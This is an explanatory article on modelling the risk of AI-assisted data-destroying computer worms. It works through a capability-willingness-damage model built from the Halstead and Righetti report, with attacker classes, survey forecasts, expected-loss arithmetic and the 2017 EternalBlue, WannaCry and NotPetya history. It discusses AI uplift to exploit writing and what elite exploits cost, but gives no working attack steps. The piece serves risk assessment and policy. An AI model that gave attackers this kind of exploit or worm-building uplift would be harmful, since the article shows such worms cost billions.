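# Modelling the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by attacker capability, willingness and damage

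## What does it mean to split cyberattack risk into capability, willingness and damage?

A risk model for cyberattacks is an explicit account of how attacks on computer systems lead to harm, how likely that harm is and how large it would be. In one common design, an analyst separately estimates what attackers are able to do (capability), what they are inclined to do (willingness) and how much their attacks cost everyone else (damage). Multiplying the three estimates gives an expected loss in dollars, which a government or company can compare with other risks.

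Interest in such models has grown because general-purpose AI systems have become good at some of the work of breaking into computers, and it is unclear how much extra harm follows. The fullest published attempt to answer this question is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group.

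### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities to infect, disrupt or take over a computer. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills, and AI models have not improved at both at the same pace.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Once the maker finds out, it usually writes a patch, a software update that fixes the flaw. Patches take time to write and more time to reach people's machines, and attackers can keep using the flaw until then.

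A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each one. Many early worms spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment, while others need no action from the victim. The payload is the part of malicious software that does what the attacker ultimately wants once it is inside a computer. Ransomware carries a payload that encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker then demands money to unlock them. A single program can be both a worm and ransomware, because the first term describes how it spreads and the second describes what its payload does. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, was both.

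### The three factors

A bicycle is locked up outside a railway station. Only a few of the people who walk past could cut the lock. Most of those people would never steal a bicycle, and some of the rest would decide against it if the ticket office had a view of the rack. If the bicycle is stolen, the owner loses its price and spends a week taking the bus. A heavier lock reduces the number of people able to steal it, a more visible rack reduces the number willing to, and a cheaper bicycle reduces the loss. Multiplying the factors makes sense because a theft requires someone both able and willing to commit it.

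In modelling cyberattack risk, capability is the probability that an attacker of a given class could carry out a given attack within a set time if it tried. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would launch the attack within a year if it could. Damage is the direct and indirect economic loss the attack would cause, in dollars.

A record of past attacks doesn't separate ability from willingness. If hobbyists have released no major worm for years, they may have lost interest or they may be unable to. Halstead and Righetti think they are mostly unable to. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was much weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. If Halstead and Righetti are right, there are still people willing to release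 such worms, and a model that combined ability and willingness into one factor would miss them until something restored their ability.

### Earlier ways of dividing risk

Defence analysts have long treated threat as capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces this rule to a 1958 article by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament, which gives it as threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent. Both terms are one side's guesses about the other, so the product is a perceived threat. It is zero if either guess is zero, so a state can reassure a rival by giving up its weapons or its hostile aims. Singer concentrated on the weapons and proposed handing them over to the United Nations. As Greenhough points out, the Soviet threat eventually disappeared because the intent did, when the Soviet Union fell.

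Singer's product has no term for damage. Computer security needs one, since most losses from attacks on information systems are small and a few are enormous. NIST, the US standards agency, published a *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* in 2012 that treats risk as a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad its impact would be. For deliberate attacks, assessors typically base the likelihood on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Targeting is also missing from Singer's product. It matters to an agency assessing its own systems, because a skilled and hostile group may have no interest in that particular agency, but it matters much less for a worm that infects whatever it can reach. The guide prescribes no arithmetic for combining these factors, so assessors can follow it without multiplying them.

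US homeland security divides risk differently. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gave the new department duties in protecting critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes the assessment involved as combining information on threat, vulnerability and consequence. The department's 2010 lexicon, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*, notes that analysts of deliberate attacks commonly measure vulnerability as the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it. This is a different sense of the word from a flaw in code. The attacker's skill has no separate term in this split, but it affects threat, because people rarely attempt what they know they can't do, and vulnerability, because it changes the chance that the target's protections fail.

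The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found this a broadly appropriate way to break down risk and organise information. But except for natural disasters, the reviewers found none of the department's methods yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) starts from how often losses occur and how large they are. In The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the industry standard for the method, the frequency of loss depends on how often attackers act against a system and on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Willingness affects how often they act. An attacker who has come into contact with a system decides whether to act by weighing the value of the prize, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. Capability affects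 the chance of success. To estimate that chance, the analyst ranks attackers by percentile and compares their rank with the highest percentile the defences can resist. If a password rule resists attackers up to the 80th percentile and the group in question ranks around the 90th, the rule will probably not keep them out.

FAIR also counts only the losses of the party responsible for the system. A hospital's estimate would leave out the damage the same worm does to a neighbouring hospital, except where the neighbour's reaction costs the first hospital money. Halstead and Righetti count losses to firms, consumers and insurers generally, which is more useful for a decision about an AI model that anyone in the world might misuse. Their model has no separate factor for the strength of defences. Better security appears mainly as lower capability, because an attacker who can't find a way into well-defended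 software is by definition not capable of the attack. A change in capability could therefore come from either attackers or defenders, and the analyst has to check which.

### Why AI raised the need for a risk model

AI companies test new models for cyber skills, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Their safety policies then mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of skill that trigger further checks or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers, acknowledges that these thresholds measure risk less directly than risk thresholds would, but defends them because capabilities are easier to measure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the policies set no thresholds for the actual risk, and that analysing capabilities alone often leaves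 out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm comes about. Benchmark scores are also only a proxy for the skills that matter.

If a model passes a test by writing a working exploit, the risk still depends on what software the exploit targets and who can use the model. The exploit could do far more damage if the software runs on a hundred million machines than if it runs on a few thousand. If only intelligence agencies can use the model, and they could already write such exploits themselves, the risk barely changes. If anyone can download the model, tens of thousands of people may have gained an ability they lacked, though some of them are defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws first. Halstead and Righetti complain that it is hard to tell whether a weak test result means that a model is safe, and equally hard to tell whether a strong one means that it is too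 risky.

In security engineering, a threat model describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a particular target. It usually doesn't estimate how much harm a new capability would add across all targets.

Another problem is that the thresholds mostly cover low-skilled attackers, as the Frontier Model Forum observes. They generally leave out the highly skilled, well-funded groups that could do the greatest harm. Almost all of the thresholds concern uplift, meaning the increase in what an attacker can do with access to an AI model. The Forum leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with decisive help for a single attacker. Testing the model alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how many attackers there are at each skill level and what they could already do.

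### Baseline and marginal risk

Suppose thieves take 50 bicycles a year from the station. Then a cheap battery-powered cutter goes on sale, nothing else changes, and thefts rise to 70 a year. The shop that sells the cutter is responsible only for the 20 extra thefts, though the other 50 are still a good reason to improve the racks.

Baseline risk is the risk assuming no further improvement in AI, and marginal risk is what a new AI capability adds to it. A government deciding how much to spend on defence cares about the total, while a company deciding whether to release a model cares mostly about the marginal risk. If a criminal uses a model to do something that existing tools already made just as easy, the attack may be expensive, but the model has not added to the risk.

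Studies use different baselines. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline includes whatever help attackers already get from it. An attack that depended on a model already in circulation would therefore count as uplift for Murray and colleagues but as background for Halstead and Righetti, and the two studies' marginal figures cannot be compared directly. A baseline that includes current AI also goes out of date. Halstead and Righetti ran their survey between July 2025 and January 2026, and report that AI models' ability to write exploits improved dramatically later in 2026. A baseline set today would be higher, so the same future model would seem to add less.

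### The five classes of attacker

Capability and willingness both depend on who the attacker is, so the model sorts attackers into five classes, TA1 to TA5. Halstead and Righetti adapted these from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, of how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their trained models. Nevo's team graded operations on five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. Halstead and Righetti instead classify each attacker by the most demanding operation it can mount.

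| Class | Most demanding operation it can mount | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | One person with some security expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no existing infrastructure | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| TA2 | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
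| TA4 | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| TA5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art; several years; up to $1 billion; infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

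The numbers in the last column are rough estimates from Halstead and Righetti's small survey of cybersecurity experts and practised forecasters. The overall pattern is probably more reliable than any single entry. By these estimates, TA2 has between 2,000 and 20,000 times as many actors as TA5. A tool that raises even a modest share of individual professionals to a level that only well-funded groups reach today would multiply the number of capable attackers many times over, whereas giving the same tool to five governments might change very little.

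The calculation has no separate term for the number of actors in each class. That number counts towards willingness instead, because a class with more actors is more likely to contain at least one who would attack. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate term might have been preferable.

An actor's class marks the most capable operation it can run, and most of what it does falls well below that level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the original definitions, under which the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. An experienced hacker who launches completely untargeted attacks is running an OC1 operation, even if that person could do more with more effort. The original OC3 level also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled employee with little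 money but a valid login. Halstead and Righetti's examples leave insiders out, which seems reasonable because an insider is a serious danger to a company guarding one secret but much less important to a worm attack, which doesn't depend on access to any particular company.

RAND acknowledges that a single scale hides real differences in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. Halstead and Righetti simplify further by treating each state as one actor, so that all of China's hacking teams count once, and by assuming that everyone in a class is equally capable. This may do little harm for five states, but it is hard to believe for a class of up to 100,000 individual professionals. The Open Group assumes instead that attackers within any one community differ in skill. These differences matter because one person can write a worm, and the best few hackers in TA2 must be far better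 than the typical one.

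## How do the three factors combine into an expected loss?

Halstead and Righetti apply the three factors to one kind of attack, the data-damaging worm, which wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many computers. WannaCry was one, and so was NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in the same year. They leave out worms built for spying, physical sabotage or recruiting machines into a network that the attacker controls, as well as worms that can rewrite their own code after release. They count only economic losses, so the total excludes a worm's diplomatic consequences. Their dollar figures therefore cover only one of the ways AI-assisted hacking could cause harm.

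### One class of attacker at a time

The model multiplies the three factors separately for each of the five classes, with capability and willingness both covering the next year. For class i, the expected loss is:

expected damageᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ × damages

Halstead and Righetti can multiply capability by willingness only because they assume that everyone in a class is equally capable. Capability describes one actor picked at random, while willingness describes the whole class. Without the assumption, if one hacker in ten had the skill and somebody among 50,000 hackers wanted to attack, the product wouldn't give the chance that the same person had both the skill and the willingness. With it, a capability of 10% means a 10% chance that the whole class can carry out the attack and a 90% chance that nobody in it can, so whoever is willing has the skill whenever anyone does.

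The damages term in the formula has no subscript, so its value is the same whether a worm comes from a hobbyist or a major state. This is a strong simplification, but it keeps the arithmetic easy because the analyst can work out the probability of an attack first, then multiply by the damages once.

Halstead and Righetti estimate capability in two parts. The first is the ability to develop what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code on the machine remotely, gains administrator privileges or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. They think this step stops most would-be attackers, a view based largely on how WannaCry and NotPetya came about. The second part is the ability to do everything else, such as writing the worm that carries the exploit and the payload that does the damage.

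They estimate the second part on the supposition that the actor already has an elite exploit, as if someone had published the code on the open internet. This makes it legitimate to multiply the two parts, because the probability of completing two steps is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The yearly chance of an attack from class i, written pᵢ, is then:

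pᵢ = exploit capabilityᵢ × capability for the remaining stepsᵢ × willingnessᵢ

### From five classes to one probability

Suppose two gangs of bicycle thieves each have a 50% chance of raiding the station tonight, and they decide independently. There is a 25% chance that both stay at home, so the chance of at least one raid is 75%, not the 100% that adding the two chances would give.

The same reasoning combines the five classes. The chance that class i does not attack this year is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these five figures together gives the chance that nobody attacks, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody does:

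P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply across all classes". The formula treats the classes as independent, like the two gangs, although one discovery or one war could affect several classes at once. When every pᵢ is small, the formula gives almost the same answer as adding, but the difference grows as attacks become more likely.

Multiplying this probability by damages gives the expected damage from the first attack. In Halstead and Righetti's example, a 20% yearly chance of a worm that would cost $10 billion gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. This figure is an average, because the worm would cost $10 billion in about one year out of five and nothing in the others.

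A 2% chance of a $100 billion worm has the same expected loss, but a government might reasonably worry about it more. Public thresholds for catastrophic AI risk mostly refer to the size of the harm. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses $1 billion in economic harm, and OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. An expected loss per year also depends on probability, so it isn't directly comparable with either threshold. Halstead and Righetti leave open how much risk is acceptable.

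The marginal risk comes from running the calculation twice. The analyst estimates capability again on the supposition that AI has reached some specified level, recomputes the expected damage and subtracts the baseline:

marginal expected damage = (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ, with the new AI)) × damages − baseline expected damage

Only capability changes in the formula. Halstead and Righetti also assume at this stage that defenders gain nothing from the same AI, so the subtraction gives the attackers' gain before anyone uses the AI to find and fix flaws.

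### Why the total stops at the first attack

A first worm could raise or lower the risk from later ones. Victims might improve their security, as Microsoft did in 2003 when it introduced regular patching in response to the worms of those years, or the worm might inspire imitators. Halstead and Righetti leave these effects out because they find them too difficult to model. They add that AI companies' safety policies are meant to deal with sudden catastrophes before a model is released, so it is useful to know how much damage could occur before society has had time to respond.

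Both reasons seem fair to me as far as they go, but the choice has a price.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the expected loss can't exceed the cost of a single worm, however many people gain the ability to write one. In 2017, a count that stopped at the first attack would have included WannaCry, which cost roughly $1 billion, and missed NotPetya, which cost roughly $10 billion. Counting only the first attack leaves out more damage as the number of capable attackers grows, so it probably underestimates the marginal figure more than the baseline.

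### A worked baseline

The table uses the medians of Halstead and Righetti's own baseline estimates, which assume a year of effort. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Class | Exploit capability | Remaining steps | Willingness | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| TA2 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| TA3 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| TA4 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
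| TA5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Combining the five rows gives about a 4.2% chance of an attack each year, or roughly one attack every 24 years. The expected loss would be about $420 million a year if the worm caused $10 billion in damage, and about $6.3 billion a year if it caused $150 billion.

States account for about 98% of this risk, even though they are the least willing of the five classes. Hobbyists almost certainly include someone who would attack, but they contribute nothing because their exploit capability rounds to zero. Individual professionals contribute about one attack every 15,000 years.

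Past attacks provide a rough check. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms between 2009 and 2025 that cost at least $1 billion, which implies about a 13% chance per year, three times the 4.2% from their medians. But both worms used exploits from a single leak of American intelligence tools. Counting the leak as one event lowers the rate to about 6% a year, which is close to 4.2%. There are too few events to distinguish between these figures.

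### Elite Exploit Uplift

To estimate marginal risk, the analyst has to specify what the new AI can do. Halstead and Righetti use a hypothetical test result called Elite Exploit Uplift. In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the most advanced AI models enables 25% of TA2 actors (individual professional hackers) to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits for them within three months of full-time work. By default, they also assume that the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it, and has no safeguards against misuse.

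This condition has the advantage of being testable. A company could recruit professional hackers, give them a model and three months, and count how many succeed, though the experiment would be expensive and the successful participants would end up with dangerous exploits. With a vaguer condition, such as "AI becomes very good at hacking", each forecaster would imagine a different model.

The first wave of the survey asked when AI would reach this level. The median expert answered 2032 and the median forecaster 2030, according to the report's chapter on current and future models. The report's executive summary puts both dates a year earlier. The forecasts came before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is much better than its predecessors at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model, released openly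 and without safeguards, would already meet the condition.

### Which input matters?

The next table changes only TA2's capabilities and keeps all other inputs at baseline. It is an illustration, whereas Halstead and Righetti's uplift calculation uses new capability estimates for every class. The 80% figure for the remaining steps is invented to represent substantial help with writing the worm.

| Change to TA2 | TA2's yearly chance | Chance from all classes | Added loss if a worm costs $10 billion |
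|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.007% | 4.2% | – |
| Remaining steps rise from 8% to 80% | 0.07% | 4.3% | $6 million a year |
| Exploit capability rises from 0.1% to 25% | 1.7% | 5.8% | $160 million a year |
| Both rise | 17% | 20.5% | $1.6 billion a year |

Raising exploit capability to 25% makes an attack from TA2 250 times as likely, but the overall chance rises by only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the new exploit writers still couldn't turn an exploit into a working worm. Helping TA2 only with the worm raises the overall chance by even less, because almost nobody in TA2 has an exploit to put in it. Making both changes raises the overall chance nearly fivefold.

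AI can therefore shift the bottleneck from one step to another. At baseline, exploit development is by far the harder step for TA2, as Halstead and Righetti say. Once AI removes most of that difficulty, the remaining steps become the main obstacle, and a further improvement in exploit writing would matter less than a modest improvement in worm writing. A company that tested its model only for exploit writing could miss the change that adds most of the risk.

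The bottom row may be unlikely, because it describes a model that is much better at one of writing exploits and writing worms than at the other. Halstead and Righetti point out that both may depend on general coding ability, so an AI that is good at one would probably be good at the other. The time periods also differ. Elite Exploit Uplift allows three months of work, while the baseline inputs allow twelve. If 25% of hackers succeed in three months, more would presumably succeed in a year, which would make 25% too low for the annual calculation.

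The other inputs can change the total much less. If TA5's exploit capability rose from 95% to 100%, the baseline chance would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. With both of TA2's capabilities raised, increasing its willingness from 85% to 99% would take the overall chance from 20.5% to about 23%. TA2 matters so much because it is highly willing to attack but has very low capability, which AI could raise.

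### The survey

Halstead and Righetti didn't want to rely only on their own inputs, so they ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some of them experts in cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, and the rest superforecasters, who had scored highly in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They chose the experts largely for their availability. Participants received about $700 on average.

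Small changes in wording can shift forecasts a great deal, so the team twice tested the questions on a few respondents and revised them. Participants then received a 16-page version of the report that left out the authors' probabilities, to avoid anchoring their answers. Halstead and Righetti now think they should have shared the full report, because they would have understood more easily why people disagreed with them.

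The first wave ran in July and August 2025, with 13 forecasters and 8 experts, two of whom completed only a shorter version. The questions covered capability and willingness over three months, both at baseline and with Elite Exploit Uplift. They also covered direct estimates of the whole risk and the effects of different release policies. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, repeated only the capability and willingness questions, but over twelve months to match the annual risk in the model. Participants could also revise their views after Anthropic reported on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. All 13 forecasters took part, but only 4 experts did.

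With only four answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so one person changing their mind could move it a long way. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* drew on 46 experts and 22 forecasters. Some of the worm survey's experts had also commented on drafts of the report, and respondents could not discuss their answers with one another. Most of the forecasts will never be scored, because they concern hypothetical test results.

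The results below apply the baseline formula to each group's second-wave medians and show how much the choice of inputs matters. Because they come from multiplying medians, they are only a rough guide to what any individual respondent believed.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2 | 0.007% | 0% | 0.03% |
| TA3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| TA4 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
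| TA5 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| Any class | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

The gap between the authors' yearly chance of such a worm (4.2%) and the experts' (38%) comes almost entirely from willingness. The median expert put the willingness of the strongest states at 35%, against the authors' 3%. If the authors kept their own capability estimates but used the experts' willingness estimates, their yearly chance would rise to about 46%. The experts' figure is hard to reconcile with history, because a 38% yearly chance implies six or seven such worms from 2009 to 2025, and there were two.

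The groups agree much more closely about capability, partly because Halstead and Righetti adjusted five of their ten capability inputs to roughly match the survey. They had little evidence on the exploit capability of TA3 and TA4, or on whether TA1 to TA3 could manage the remaining steps. The adjustment was a sensible way to handle weak evidence, but those five inputs can't count as independent confirmation of the survey.

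### Simulating the uncertainty

Multiplying single best guesses doesn't show how wrong the answer might be, so Halstead and Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input at random from a range of plausible values, calculates the expected damage, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% confidence interval is the range that contains the central 90% of results.

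Halstead and Righetti tried two distribution shapes for capability and willingness. A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail that can run past 100%, so they had to cut it off there, which slightly distorts inputs close to certainty. A beta distribution always stays between 0 and 100%. The median expected damages under the two typically differed by less than 20%, which is far smaller than the disagreement over willingness.

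The damage input matters far more, and the report gives three different ranges for it:

- $10 billion to $150 billion is the authors' judgement of what a worm could cost today, from their chapter on damage. The model run on their own inputs presumably uses this range.
- $1 billion to $150 billion is the range they combine with the survey respondents' capability and willingness estimates.
- $10 billion to $100 billion is the range they apply to the direct estimates, where they had asked about worms causing at least $10 billion of damage.

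The survey didn't ask about damages, because the authors thought that estimating them required knowledge of economics more than of cybersecurity. All three groups' results therefore depend on the authors' view of what a worm would cost. With the third range, the direct estimates imply a median baseline loss from the first major worm of $2.4 billion a year for experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year for superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion).

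The lower end of the range has a large effect on the central loss. On a multiplicative scale, where each step multiplies the loss by the same amount, the midpoint of $1 billion to $150 billion is about $12 billion, while the midpoint of $10 billion to $150 billion is about $39 billion. Switching from the first range to the second would roughly triple the central loss without any change in assumptions about attackers.

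### The added damage

Halstead and Righetti conclude from the model that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Within each group, the upper end of the 90% interval for expected damage is between 10 and 100 times the lower end. In a shorter summary of the report, they say only that the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year, which is about as precise as the inputs allow.

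In the illustrative figures for TA2, where a worm costs $12 billion to $39 billion, raising only TA2's exploit capability to 25% adds about $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion a year. Raising its capability for the remaining steps to 80% as well adds about $2 billion to $6 billion. So on the authors' baseline inputs, an increase in the billions probably requires AI to help with more than the exploit, or to help classes besides TA2.

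The median estimates of total expected loss from the authors, experts and superforecasters usually fall within a factor of ten of one another. But the three groups disagree substantially about which attackers would cause the damage, especially when AI provides the uplift. This makes their agreement on the total less reassuring, because a high estimate for one class of attacker can offset a low estimate for another.

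## What makes an actor capable of a damaging attack?

To make money by stealing a bicycle, a thief has to cut the lock, get away from the station and find a buyer. Suppose 1% of would-be thieves can cut the lock, and 90% of those who reach each later step succeed at it. About 0.8% of would-be thieves can then complete all three steps. A cutter that anyone could use would raise this share to 81%, while a website that guaranteed a buyer would raise it only to 0.9%.

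A cyberattack is a chain of steps, and the hardest step, the bottleneck, largely determines who can carry it out. An AI company that knows which step is the bottleneck knows which skill to test for. This reasoning fails if attackers can get around that step, because they then don't need the skill.

### Why an elite exploit might be the hardest step

Halstead and Righetti hypothesize that, for destructive worms, creating an elite exploit is substantially harder than all the other tasks combined. If they are right, an AI model that could supply the exploit would enable many more people to create worms that cause over $1 billion in damage.

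Each part of the definition of an elite exploit matches something a damaging worm needs. The exploit must work without any action by the victim, because a worm that requires people to open an attachment spreads slowly. Many people won't open it, and defenders can warn the rest. Running code remotely lets the worm install itself and its payload on each new machine. Administrator privileges let it destroy backups as well as ordinary files and move more easily through an office network. The definition requires 10 million vulnerable systems because a worm can only damage computers that run the flawed software.

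This explains why an attacker would want an elite exploit, but it doesn't show that the attacker has no other options, and Halstead and Righetti say they are less sure about that.

### The 2017 leak

The best evidence comes from 2017, when a leak gave everyone the same exploit at once. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built the exploit, called EternalBlue, by 2012 at the latest. It attacked a file-sharing feature of Windows, and the NSA used it for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then stole it, along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft early in 2017, when about 400 million computers were vulnerable, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. Many users had not installed the patch when the Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April.

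North Korea's WannaCry followed on 12 May. The worm searched local networks and random internet addresses for vulnerable computers, entered them with EternalBlue, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 machines. Within seven hours, a security researcher had found a kill switch in the code, which stopped the worm from encrypting more systems and greatly slowed its spread.

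Russia released the NotPetya worm on 27 June. Russian hackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. From there, the worm spread through each firm's internal network using EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data. It also reached foreign companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, whose Ukrainian computers were linked to its networks elsewhere.

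WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the historical dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, and both came within three months of the EternalBlue leak. An early version of WannaCry also fits their hypothesis. Security researchers found it on 9 February 2017, two months before the leak, and it had no means of spreading. North Korea seems to have had much of a worm already, but not the exploit.

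A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA tools. Some observers thought it was more complex than WannaCry, but it carried no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks after press coverage. Nobody has established how skilled the developer was or how many people worked on it. The case still adds a little support, because another complex worm appeared soon after the exploits became freely available.

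North Korea and Russia may have used somebody else's leaked exploits because they had nothing as good, in which case the leak removed the main technical obstacle. Or they may have had equally good exploits and kept them for spying, since using one in a worm exposes it and soon makes it useless. They lost little by using the leaked exploits, because Microsoft had already released the patch.

Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects a very large attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it would make no sense for an attacker to use up its best resources on everything (Axios, *The Big One*, 2026).

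Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably build elite exploits in 2017 and that North Korea was less likely to be able to. They don't choose between the two explanations, but argue that either way, elite exploits were in short supply even for states.

The distinction between capability and willingness matters for the model. If North Korea had no such exploit, the leak raised its capability. If Russia was saving its own, the leak made Russia more willing to attack, because it could do so without using up that exploit. An AI model that made exploits plentiful could have the same effect on states that already have a few. The marginal-risk formula would leave out this effect because it changes capability and holds willingness constant.

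### What it takes to make an elite exploit

Market prices also indicate how difficult exploits are to develop. Brokers who buy exploits and resell them to governments pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. One broker, Crowdfense, has raised its highest advertised price from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Software companies typically pay researchers $100,000 to $1 million for reporting an exploit against a single type of device. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue would be worth millions of dollars today, perhaps around $10 million.

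Elite exploits sell for millions, which is fairly strong evidence that few individual hackers can write them. If many could, competition should push the price down. For example, if 1% of 50,000 individual professionals could each write one a year, 500 would reach the market annually, and the price would be unlikely to stay in the millions.

Price is a less reliable guide to how hard any one exploit is to make. Buyers often can't test an exploit before paying for it, so they offer less than a good one is worth. Prices have risen, which could be because better security has made exploits harder to find, or because exploits have become more valuable now that more economic activity depends on software.

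Halstead and Righetti also estimate what EternalBlue cost to develop. According to press reports, NSA analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A salary of $130,000 plus 40% for overheads comes to $182,000 per analyst. Nobody outside the agency knows how many analysts took part, so Halstead and Righetti try one, three and five, which gives $182,000, $546,000 and $910,000 in 2012 dollars. They settle on $100,000 to $1 million as a reasonable range for the cost of developing elite exploits in general.

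That range may be too low because it counts one successful project and leaves out failed ones. If only one attempt in five succeeded, the average cost of a working exploit would be about five times as high, which would help explain why prices are so far above the estimated cost. Defences have also improved since 2012. EternalBlue could take complete control of a machine by itself, but an attacker today would probably need to combine three or four exploits to do the same.

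Halstead and Righetti compare these costs with each class's budget. For one operation, a TA1 attacker has at most $1,000 and a TA2 attacker at most $10,000, far less than the estimated cost of an elite exploit. A TA3 group with $1 million could probably afford one. But almost all of the estimated cost is salary, which a hacker working alone doesn't have to pay. On the lowest assumption, EternalBlue took one person about a year, and the survey question gives each attacker a year. Individuals are therefore more likely to be held back by a lack of skill than a lack of money.

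If so, a few exceptional individuals might already be capable. Orange Tsai, a hacker who reports flaws so that companies can fix them, led the team that found the vulnerabilities behind an elite 2021 exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Someone with that ability is far more skilled than the typical TA2 hacker, but the model doesn't include this difference.

### The known cases since 2020

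Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, keeps a public list of zero-day exploits that attackers have used. Halstead and Righetti had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, search the 287 entries from 2020 to 2026 for exploits that plausibly count as elite. It found four from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025. They call the analysis preliminary, and nobody outside their project has validated it.

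Seven of the nine were exploits for phones and messaging apps, and commercial spyware companies developed several of them. The other two attacked Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint servers, and hackers linked to China used them. It isn't clear that either product runs on 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti exclude the exploit behind the 2001 Code Red worm because it fell short of that number, reaching at most a few hundred thousand exposed servers.

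None of the nine attacks traces back to a hobbyist or an individual professional. The list is incomplete, because an exploit can stay secret for years, as EternalBlue did. But secrecy is mostly useful to spies, and if ordinary criminals or vandals had elite exploits, some would probably have used them in ways that made the news.

The Exchange case also shows that an elite exploit doesn't always lead to a worm. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the exploit to break into tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft judged that a worm could have used it too, but no worm on the scale of WannaCry followed. This fits the idea that states often have better uses for their exploits than worms.

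### The steps that remain

After the 2017 leak, tens of thousands of individual professionals could download the same tools as North Korea, and some presumably wanted to use them. Yet no hobbyist, lone professional or criminal group launched a comparable attack. Halstead and Righetti conclude that even with the exploit available, writing the rest of the worm was still difficult for people at those levels.

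The short time available weakens this evidence. An attack with the leaked exploits would have worked for only an estimated three months, until enough people had installed the patch. North Korea and Russia had also started early. Work on NotPetya began in December 2016, and the Russian hackers may have had the NSA exploits by February, two months before everyone else. A lone hacker who started on 14 April and needed six months would have finished too late. So the absence of other worms is better evidence of what such people could do in three months than of what they could do in the twelve that the model allows. Criminal groups may also have been capable of such an attack but unwilling to carry it out.

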